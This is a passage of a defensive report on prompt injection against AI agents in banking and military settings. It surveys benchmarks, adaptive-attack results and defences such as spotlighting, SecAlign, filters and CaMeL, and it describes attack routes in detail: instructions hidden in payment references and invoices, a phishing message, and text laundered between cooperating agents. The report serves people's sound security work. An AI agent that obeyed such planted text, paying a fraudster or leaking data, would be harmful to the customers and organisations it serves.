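Across ten models, the attack success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. Several models were most vulnerable in insurance, where the rate reached 65.2% for Qwen3-Max, while lending was generally safer. Yang and colleagues suggest that lending decisions follow numerical thresholds, whereas insurance claims involve exceptions and urgent pleas that give an attacker more ways to argue. If they are right, a firm could lower its risk by giving the agent less discretion, whichever model it uses.

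Yang and colleagues also counted the weaknesses for which at least one of the eight techniques worked. Every model looks worse on this measure than on its average success rate. At least one technique worked for 92 of the 107 weaknesses against Qwen3-Max, 28 against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Haiku had a lower average success rate than Sonnet (6.7% against 7.4%). A firm that expects a single unskilled attempt might therefore prefer Haiku, while one that expects an attacker to keep trying different techniques might prefer Sonnet.

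FinVault is less informative about indirect injection. Its attacks arrive as user requests, and Yang and colleagues classify only 214 of the 856 as prompt injection. Half are jailbreaks, and the rest rely on false authority or emotional pressure. The benchmark mainly measures how an agent handles a dishonest customer or colleague, so a bank worried about malicious instructions hidden in payment references would learn more from AgentDojo. FinVault's success rate also counts a leaked record and a large fraudulent transfer equally, a limitation Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

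The ten models are no longer current, and later work has used FinVault mostly to test controls. *FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cut the success rate of 107 attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, but its agent, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, approved only about 40% of legitimate cases with or without the control.

### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

A high score against a published set of attacks does not show whether a defence stops injection in general or only recognises those particular texts. Developers can train on published attacks, and they are likely to start by fixing the ones that worked on earlier models. A real attacker whose text is blocked can change it and try again.

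Debenedetti and colleagues foresaw this and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. In their tests, even choosing the best of four existing attacks for each case raised the success rate by another 10%. Many developers of defences nevertheless continued to test against fixed attacks. Of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' survey, 14 used automated search to find effective text, while most defences and benchmarks still relied on handwritten attacks. Wang and colleagues warn that this reliance creates a "false sense of security".

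In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-examined 12 published defences using adaptive attacks, which the tester adjusts to the particular defence (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
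|---|---|---|
| Prompting: wording or markers that tell the model which text to obey | 3 | Above 95% for all three; fixed attacks had managed as little as 1% against two of them |
| Training: further training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100%; one had reported 2% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks |
| Filters: separate programs that look for hostile text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
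| Secret checks: hidden tests that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, when the attacker knew its design; the other failed in every case |

Two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks, and the rest address prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the rates do not show which of the 12 is best.

They also held a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against one prompting defence and 69 against one secret check. Without the number of attempts, these totals do not show which was easier to beat.

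The 90% figure is not a forecast for a bank, because Nasr and colleagues had ample computing power and their automated attacks on filters had access to the filter's confidence in each verdict, which an outsider sending payments would not normally have. They tested whether a defence could be beaten and left the question of what resources that takes for later work. Much of the hostile text researchers have found on the open web is crude, and a fixed set of attacks may represent it fairly well. But a foreign intelligence service or an organised fraud group has the resources to adapt its attacks, so the original near-zero scores were nearly useless for judging the risk from those adversaries.

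An attacker's first attempt can be a poor guide to a longer campaign. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had a language model play the attacker in 21 scenarios, reading the defender's replies and changing its approach each round. The success rate on the first turn alone was between 0% and 1%, so a test that stopped there would have made every defender look almost perfectly secure.

### What repetition does to a small success rate

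Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance. If a better defence cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but the attacker can restore it to 63% by making ten times as many attempts. At two cents a payment, as in the bunq demonstration, those 1,000 attempts would cost €20.

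The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and neither is quite true. Two systems could each have an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt across 100 scenarios. If each attempt on the first system has a 1% chance of succeeding in every scenario, an attacker who tries each scenario 100 times will succeed at least once in about 63 of them. If attacks on the second system always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, the attacker will succeed in only that one scenario, however many attempts they make.

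Real models seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would predict success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The large gap at 100 attempts most likely arose because some targets were much harder than others.

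Other kinds of dependence between attempts can increase the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt. Outcomes are also linked when an attacker sends the same text to many customers, because their assistants run on copies of the same model. The bank might then suffer no successful attacks on most days and hundreds on one, with the same long-run average as if they were spread out. However, repeated attempts are easier to detect. The formula helps explain why a 1% failure rate is not small, but it can't replace a test that measures repeated attempts directly.

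### Scores for recent models

Anthropic's July test of Claude Opus 5 measured how often attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% was the lowest of any model in the comparison, which Schneier reproduced. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, had rates of 2.6% and 5.9%. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%, hardly better than the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and the other GPT-5.6 variants did worse than Sol.

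Ranking these models against each other is reasonable because they faced the same test with the same number of attempts. The gap between 2% and 20% is too large to dismiss as noise. However, Anthropic published the comparison, and the test uses a fixed collection of attacks, so it may overstate the resistance of any model whose developer has trained against similar attacks.

Figures from different tests are harder to compare, even when the model is the same. The table below combines results for four generations of Anthropic's Opus models. The figures for Opus 4.6, and for Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, come from Anthropic's safety reports, as cited by VentureBeat, a technology news site.

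| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test | 1 / 100 | 4.7% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Fixed collection of attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no added safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
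| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 5 | Fixed collection of attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |

Opus 4.8 has a single-attempt rate of 0.5% in one row and 7.03% in another, a fourteenfold difference. The two settings differ in the agent's task and in whether the attacker adapted. The 0% for Opus 4.6 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 also come from unrelated tests, so they don't show that Anthropic's models have become less secure.

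The success rate also depends on whether it is counted by scenario or by attempt. In the browser test of Opus 5 without added safeguards, attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios and broke 11 of them. That is a success rate of 8.5% by scenario, but the rate by attempt could be anywhere from 0.9%, if one attempt succeeded in each of the 11, to 8.5%, if all ten did. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 gave both figures for its browser tests, as VentureBeat explained, and a buyer should ask other suppliers for both.

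No attack on Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards on succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is an excellent result, but the sample is too small to establish that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 2.3% of scenarios, a run of 129 without a failure would still occur about one time in twenty. This calculation also depends on the scenarios being typical of what attackers will try, and future attacks may differ.

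Even within one benchmark, model rankings may change when the test conditions change. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports this problem in a comparison of 13 models from six providers on all four parts of AgentDojo.

Anthropic has released stronger models since July. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the safety report on Anthropic's September release, notes improved resistance to indirect injection. The November report on Fable 5.2 again has a section on injection in agents among its safety tests, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A bank choosing between Fable 5.2, a GPT-6 model and Gemini 4 needs results for those exact versions, from one test, with the tools and safeguards it intends to use. The July ranking does not provide these results. Results also varied among the GPT-5.6 variants, so a model's family name is a poor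 guide to its resistance.

### Testing military work

None of these tests simulates a military workflow. AgentDojo covers office work, messaging, travel and banking, and FinVault covers finance. The published results for Anthropic's models concern coding, web browsing and general computer use. The attack papers in Wang and colleagues' survey include a financial target and a medical one, but no military system.

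AgentDojo's office suite, which includes emails, a calendar and shared files, is the nearest public substitute for the staff officer's summarising assistant. Testers could use it to check whether a hostile message would make the assistant forward a document to an outsider. But an injection that only made the summary omit a report would leave the mailbox and files unchanged, so checking them would not reveal the attack. AgentDojo's scoring code can also examine an answer's text, but someone would have to decide in advance which facts each summary must contain. Testers could then run the same reports with and without hostile text and compare the number of missing facts, since the model may omit some even without an attack.

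## Training models and filtering text to resist injection

An operator can try to stop a model from obeying hostile text in three ways: mark outside text so the model can recognise it, train the model to ignore instructions in that text, or use a separate filter to inspect the model's inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues tested defences of all three kinds, and their adaptive attacks beat nearly every one. Operators still use these controls because they stop most cruder attacks and some make the better attacks harder to build.

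### Marking untrusted text

A bank's software can identify which words in the context window came from a payment reference, because it fetched them, but the model receives everything as one run of text. With spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, the software alters outside text before adding it to the context window, so that its origin stays visible to the model. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model never to follow instructions in text altered this way.

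*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of spotlighting. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the outside text. Datamarking puts a marker throughout the text, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character. Encoding converts the text into a standard code, such as base64, that a capable model can read.

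To test them, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model replied with the keyword and nothing else. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, a warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiting roughly halved the success rate from about 60%, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the success rate was 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

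Nobody adjusted these attacks to the defence. Hines and colleagues themselves advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the markers can get round it. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for each request, so that a leaked marker is of little use against later requests. If the software picks *k* characters from a set of *N*, there are *N*ᵏ possible markers, so five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million. However, prompting defences failed in Nasr's adaptive tests, which suggests that an attacker may not need the marker.

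Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply, although the stronger GPT-4 handled encoded text well. A decoding error could change an amount or an account number, so a bank would need to test encoding on its own records first. It would also need to log the original text beside the altered version, because a reviewer would struggle to read the altered version alone.

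Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting works, but they suspect that altering outside text moves it into a different region of the model's internal representations. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a different explanation. It describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of retrieved emails. This worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, which made the model less likely to read them as an instruction but left summaries mostly intact. If that explanation is right, the model has not learned to tell which text came from whom. The protection may also be weaker in some languages, which would matter to an intelligence analyst who reads foreign sources.

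Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices. Callers who could imitate the tones made free calls until the companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel for instructions, and spotlighting does not create one.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

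Marking depends on the model following an explanation in its prompt. Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples.

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, even those written by strangers. It proposes that models rank the system prompt first, the user's request second and tool results last, and follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of such conflicts. The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations more heavily when they override higher-ranked instructions. The extra levels could let a bank rank its own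 rules above a department's, and both above a customer's request.

Unlike an operating system, which blocks forbidden operations whatever a program requests, a trained model has only a learned tendency to refuse. There is little public evidence of how strong this tendency is, because OpenAI has not released its method. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI reportedly trained this way, and one fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time. They could not run their strongest attacks, which need access to a model's internals.

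StruQ (structured queries) combines marking with training. Ordinary software puts the operator's instructions and outside data in separate labelled slots. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data slot contains a stray instruction and the correct answer ignores it. In tests reported in *StruQ* (2024), the trained models withstood a wide range of handwritten attacks, including adaptive ones. They improved less against optimised attacks, in which software searches for text that works on a particular model.

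### SecAlign and its pairs of answers

Chen and colleagues attributed StruQ's weakness to training the model only on good answers. SecAlign trains it on both good and bad ones. Suppose a training example asks for a one-line summary of a shipping notice. The developer's software takes an unrelated question from another example, such as who wrote a certain novel, and adds it to the notice. The preferred answer is the summary, and the rejected answer is the novelist's name. Both answers are already in the training collection, so nobody has to write or label anything.

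The model then learns from each pair through direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching models which of two answers people prefer. For any answer *y* to the input with the stray question in it, the training software computes how much more likely the answer has become:

$$r(y) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The model in training gives the answer the probability *p*_new, and a frozen copy of the original model gives it *p*_old. Training then minimises

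$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(\text{preferred}) - \log r(\text{rejected})]\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The two models are identical at the start, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the trained model becomes more likely than the original to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

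The term for the rejected answer matters because a model can produce so many different answers that making a good one more likely does not necessarily make a particular bad one much less likely. On Llama-7B, a small Meta model, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the rejected answer to about −140 and SecAlign lowered it to about −300, without making the preferred answer less likely.

Chen and colleagues then tested the trained models with three kinds of attack, each optimised against the defended model with full access to its internals. The test is therefore adaptive, and it gives attackers more access than they would have in most real situations. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack.

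| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

The handwritten attacks in the same study never succeeded against SecAlign, and the quality of the models' ordinary answers did not fall. However, the main test used only 208 examples and one attacker goal, making the model print a set phrase. The study also measured quality on requests with a single legitimate instruction, and Chen and colleagues warned that they did not know how SecAlign would handle several.

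*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and found that the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed when not under attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent, that is often the user's request. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and a model trained this way returned an empty reply. The attack success rate was 0%, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the problem.

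The revised method, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the stray instructions at the beginning of the data. It also takes the preferred and rejected answers from the model itself, rather than from an older model with a different style. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate against the 70B model fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The model's utility rose to 84.5%, but the researchers could not fully explain this improvement and did not see it in other models. The results for Qwen3.6-27B are probably more representative. Its attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, and its utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

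Meta-SecAlign also made the 70B model better at handling commands as text. When asked to rewrite sentences phrased as commands, the trained model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model, which often carried out the command instead. Military reports often quote orders, and an AI assistant for staff officers has to summarise those orders without acting on them.

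An adaptive, optimised attack succeeded against the 70B model 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% before training and 53.8% with the original SecAlign. The rate was 8% in the earlier study, which used a smaller model. The researchers write that prompt injection "is not solved". Their method also assumes that the system can identify trusted text in advance, so it offers no protection where the agent must work out which instructions in a document to follow.

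The same study found that attack success varied widely with the type of task. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, now an old model, only 0.2% of AgentDojo's attacks on agents succeeded, compared with 52.6% of attacks in SEP, a benchmark that hides instructions in the material for ordinary text tasks. A summarising assistant's work is closer to the tasks in SEP.

### Learning from failed attempts

Self-reflection fine-tuning, a four-stage method that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, has a model make mistakes and then trains it on an explanation of those mistakes. Wang and colleagues developed it in response to what they see as a flaw in methods like SecAlign, which is that they teach a model to suppress familiar patterns.

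1. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invents attacker goals that the available tools could carry out. Software inserts them at random positions in records of agents completing ordinary tasks.
2. The model in training proposes three actions at each step of these altered records. Some of them follow the attacker.
3. Claude, which knows the correct action, writes a reflection. It restates the user's goal, points out the injected instruction and explains what would probably happen if the agent took each of the proposed actions.
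4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write such a reflection and then take the correct action.

The training set was small, combining 402 user tasks and 38 attacker goals into 3,698 records. None of it involved banking, so AgentDojo's banking tasks are a fair test of whether the training works in a new domain. With Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks on these tasks fell from 39 of 144 to 8, and the number of tasks completed when there was no attack rose from 4 of 16 to 7. Meta-SecAlign, trained on the same base model, allowed only two successful attacks but completed only four tasks. It was therefore more secure but less useful, and neither model completed enough tasks for a bank to deploy it.

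Self-reflection has a clearer advantage against adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defence, rewarding it for successful attacks. By the end, attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and less than 20% against the self-reflection models. The improvement seems to come from the comparison of actions. When the researchers removed the analysis of the model's own bad proposals but kept the restated goal and the identified injection, the final attack success rate on Qwen3-8B rose from 17% to 65%.

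The protection depends on letting the model reason before it acts. When reasoning was switched off to save time, attack success on the banking tasks rose from 4.9% to 30.6%. Training also lowered Qwen3-8B's utility without attacks across all of AgentDojo, from 60.8% to 51.6%, so the gain in usefulness on Llama did not hold for every model. All the models tested had eight billion parameters or fewer, and nobody has yet shown the same effect on a model that a bank would trust with payments.

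### Filters before and after the model

A bank that rents a model from a supplier usually cannot retrain it in these ways, but it can put a filter around the model. Most filters are classifiers, smaller models that score how likely a piece of text is to contain an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text or raises an alert.

PromptShield is a filter of this kind that checks text before it reaches the model. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (*PromptShield*, 2025) trained it on about 20,000 English examples, half harmless and half containing injections. The harmless half included ordinary chatbot conversations, which other filters often flagged by mistake. An application can run the filter on each request before sending it to the model, or the model's supplier can run it for every customer.

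Because nearly all real traffic is harmless, Jacob and colleagues set an acceptable false-alarm rate and then measured how many attacks each filter caught at that rate.

| Filter | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta's first version) | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 65.3% |

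Meta had reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate on Meta's own data, so a supplier's figure may be a poor guide to performance on other data. PromptShield's lead may also shrink on other data, because its training and test examples share several attack types, though not their exact phrasing, and the researchers chose its thresholds using the test data, which they later regretted. They also left optimised attacks and tool calls out of the test, so it was not adaptive and did not cover agents.

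LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in April 2025, places checks at several points in an agent's work. PromptGuard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, checks text from users and tools. AlignmentCheck, which runs on a full-size language model, checks the agent's reasoning and planned tool calls and stops the agent if either departs from the user's request. CodeShield checks any code the agent writes for security flaws. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* explains that the classifier was trained on a large collection of known attacks and processes 512 tokens at a time, so software has to split a long report into segments and scan each one.

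LlamaFirewall reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 17.6% to 1.7% across ten models, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*. Its classifier, PromptGuard 2, reduced the rate to 7.5% on its own, according to Daniel Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026). On those figures, the other checks stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that PromptGuard 2 missed. Meta runs LlamaFirewall in its own products, but Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues called AlignmentCheck experimental at its release in *LlamaFirewall* (2025).

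Good AgentDojo scores are also easier to achieve than they seem. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes two simple filters, one that trims what an agent sends to its tools and one that cleans what comes back. The filters achieved either zero or the lowest attack success rate on four public benchmarks. The researchers attributed these results to flawed measures of success and programming errors in the benchmarks.

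### Why a filter can miss text that later does harm

Whether a sentence is an attack often depends on who wrote it and where it appears. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which is an ordinary instruction when a customer types it to an assistant but an attack when it is in a stranger's document. A filter that receives only the sentence cannot tell these cases apart.

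According to Blue41, the filters at bunq failed because they checked each payment reference on its own when it arrived. A reference is one short database field, and it can do harm only after the software places it beside account details and the bank's own instructions, perhaps days later.

Filters that look for known phrases have the most trouble. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a pattern-matching tool caught only about 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections on three outside benchmarks. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. Making a classifier more sensitive causes more false alarms. *PIShield* (2025) found that several detectors raised extremely high numbers of false alarms on long documents, which make up most of what intelligence and compliance teams read.

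A check works better after retrieval, where it can compare the user's question, the retrieved records and the draft answer. AlignmentCheck works roughly this way. A bank could also add a rule that blocks any reply asking a customer to log in again, which would have stopped the phishing message at bunq without detecting the injection. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* points out that most filters on the market do not cover this step, because their makers trained them on an agent's inputs and outputs rather than on the data moving inside it. Even a check with full context would struggle to catch a summary that leaves out one report without saying so, because the summary still looks like what the officer asked for.

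### Are lower odds worth having?

Critics such as David C object that none of these controls gives the model the boundary it lacks between instructions and data. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. The results of adaptive attacks support this view. They succeeded 47% of the time against a model trained specifically to resist injection, so that training would not stop a determined attacker. The survey by Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind self-reflection, tested eight defences and found that none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

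Few defenders claim that any one of these controls is enough. Chen and colleagues do not regard SecAlign as a standalone solution and recommend combining it with filters and controls on the wider system. David C also sees value in making attacks harder, for example by marking data. The argument for combining controls is that several imperfect ones can together stop most attacks. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model obeys 10%, only 1% succeed, provided the two failures are unrelated. If the same attacks get past both, the figure could be as high as 10%. Carefully written attacks may well do so, so a bank should test the controls together rather than multiply the suppliers' figures.

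Attackers also have to do more work. One of the optimised attacks used against SecAlign took over 30 minutes of computing for each example and needed access to the model's internals. An outsider attacking a model on a supplier's servers has no such access. A bank or a military headquarters that runs a freely downloadable model gives up part of this advantage, because an attacker can download the same model and practise on it unobserved. Filters help a little, because blocked messages may show that someone is testing the system, but only if the operator keeps them and somebody reviews them.

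The value of making injection less likely to succeed depends on what other controls could prevent the harm. If ordinary software already limits what a payments agent can send, marking, training and filtering mainly reduce how often that limit is needed. For a summarising assistant, they are the main protection, and a headquarters that uses one would still need an officer to compare some of the summaries with the original reports.

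## System designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

Marking, training and filtering all aim to make a model less likely to obey hostile text. Other designs assume that the model will sometimes obey it, and use ordinary software to decide which actions the model's output can trigger. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind these designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

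Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to pay that morning's invoice from Harland Cleaning, a regular supplier. A fraudster with access to the supplier's email has raised the total from €4,800 to €9,400, replaced the account number with their own and added an instruction for any AI system that reads the file to make a second payment. An ordinary agent would read the altered invoice into the same context window as the clerk's request before deciding whom to pay.

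### CaMeL and the tampered invoice

Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") in March 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design using a request to email a colleague, and the same steps apply to the invoice.

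The first model, the planner, sees the clerk's request and a description of the available tools, but never the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language:

```
invoice = read_invoice("Harland Cleaning", today)
account = ask_reader("Which account should we pay?", invoice)
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total?", invoice)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
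```

The second model, the reader, handles the invoice and has no tools. When the interpreter reaches the second and third lines, it passes the reader each line's question with the invoice, then stores the answers as "account" and "amount". The planner never receives these answers. The passage about a second payment may well fool the reader, but it cannot pay anyone, and the program contains only one payment.

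The false account number needs a separate control, because the model that reads the invoice would copy the number even if nobody had injected an instruction. Willison proposed splitting the work between two models in 2023, and the CaMeL researchers pointed out that this design stops an attacker from adding a step to the plan but not from changing the data that a step uses.

CaMeL therefore tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the tags as recording where a value came from and who may read it. The invoice came from outside, so it is untrusted. The account number and the amount derive from it, so the interpreter labels them untrusted too.

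Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule that forbids any payment with an untrusted recipient or amount. This rule stops the payment to the fraudster.

The rule would also block payment of every genuine invoice, since an honest supplier's account number comes from the same kind of file. The company could have the clerk approve each blocked payment. It could also give the planner a tool that looks up suppliers in the company's own register, and relax the rule to accept untrusted amounts of up to €10,000.

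| Value | Where it came from | Label | Under the relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The clerk's request | Trusted | Used to search the register |
| Account number on the invoice | The invoice, through the reader | Untrusted | Blocked as a recipient |
| Account number in the register | The company's records | Trusted | Allowed |
| €9,400 total | The invoice, through the reader | Untrusted | Allowed, because it is below €10,000 |

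The assistant now pays the right supplier nearly double the real bill. Every part of CaMeL has worked as intended, but the false amount gets through because it is within the limit. To catch it, the company needs another check in ordinary software, such as comparing the amount with the purchase order.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical proof that, in systems of this kind, changing data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. Whatever the fraudster writes in the invoice, the account number from the register stays the same. But the proof assumes the labels are correct. If staff update the register whenever a supplier emails new bank details, the fraudster can send such an email before the invoice, and the false account number will then carry a trusted label.

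### How well CaMeL works in tests

*How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, a page by Schmidt Sciences, one of the project's funders, reports that CaMeL resisted all known injection attacks in the original study and could still do most of its intended tasks. Later tests by other teams had more mixed results for how many tasks it could complete.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with undefended agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no defence and in 0.2% when every agent ran CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (from 36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 withstood every attack without CaMeL, so the test could not show a benefit for that model. They caution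 that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

These tests ran with no policies enabled, so they measure only the effect of separating the planner from the reader. In the same configuration, the system would have put the false account number from the invoice straight into the payment.

The separation alone makes agents complete fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

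Policies block some legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without any attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In 22 others, the plan did not do what the user wanted, and policies blocked most of the remaining 26. CaMeL completed six of the 16 banking tasks.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports an even lower figure for CaMeL. An adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Part of the gap may come from the adaptation. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before the tool has returned any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to AgentDojo, and a bank would have to write them for each of its own tools.

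### Teams of agents and plans checked in advance

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent assign work to others. Suppose one agent summarises the invoice and a coordinating agent sends the summary to a payments agent. The payments agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planner reads the whole summary as a trusted request, including anything the fraudster slipped into it. Even though each agent runs CaMeL correctly, the text loses its "untrusted" label when it passes from one agent to the next.

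Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it with three agents running GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database caused the last agent to also email the data to an outsider. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in their larger test worked this way.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents one channel for instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and another for data, which the planner can refer to by name but cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With multi-CaMeL, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the five models, and performance on AssetOpsBench fell by an additional 3.2 percentage points on average.

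CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues at Edinburgh, Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, addresses another weakness. CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, as it is about to happen, so they are a poor way to express a rule about the order of events. CaMeLoT turns the planner's program into a map of all the paths it could take and checks the map before any tool runs. A company could require a purchase-order check before any payment:

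$$\mathbf{A}\,[\,\neg\,\text{pay}\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ \text{match}\,]$$

In this notation, **A** means "on every path" and **U** means "until", so on every path the rule forbids payment until the match has taken place. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker produces an example of the fault, which the planner uses to rewrite the plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on a simulated security team that investigates alerts and disconnects infected computers. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, including one that skipped human approval, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result illustrates the new kind of rule but is not a fair comparison of the two systems. CaMeLoT cannot replace the checks made while a plan runs. It could reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies, because some depend on facts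 that nobody knows in advance, such as who has access to a shared file when the plan runs.

### Six design patterns

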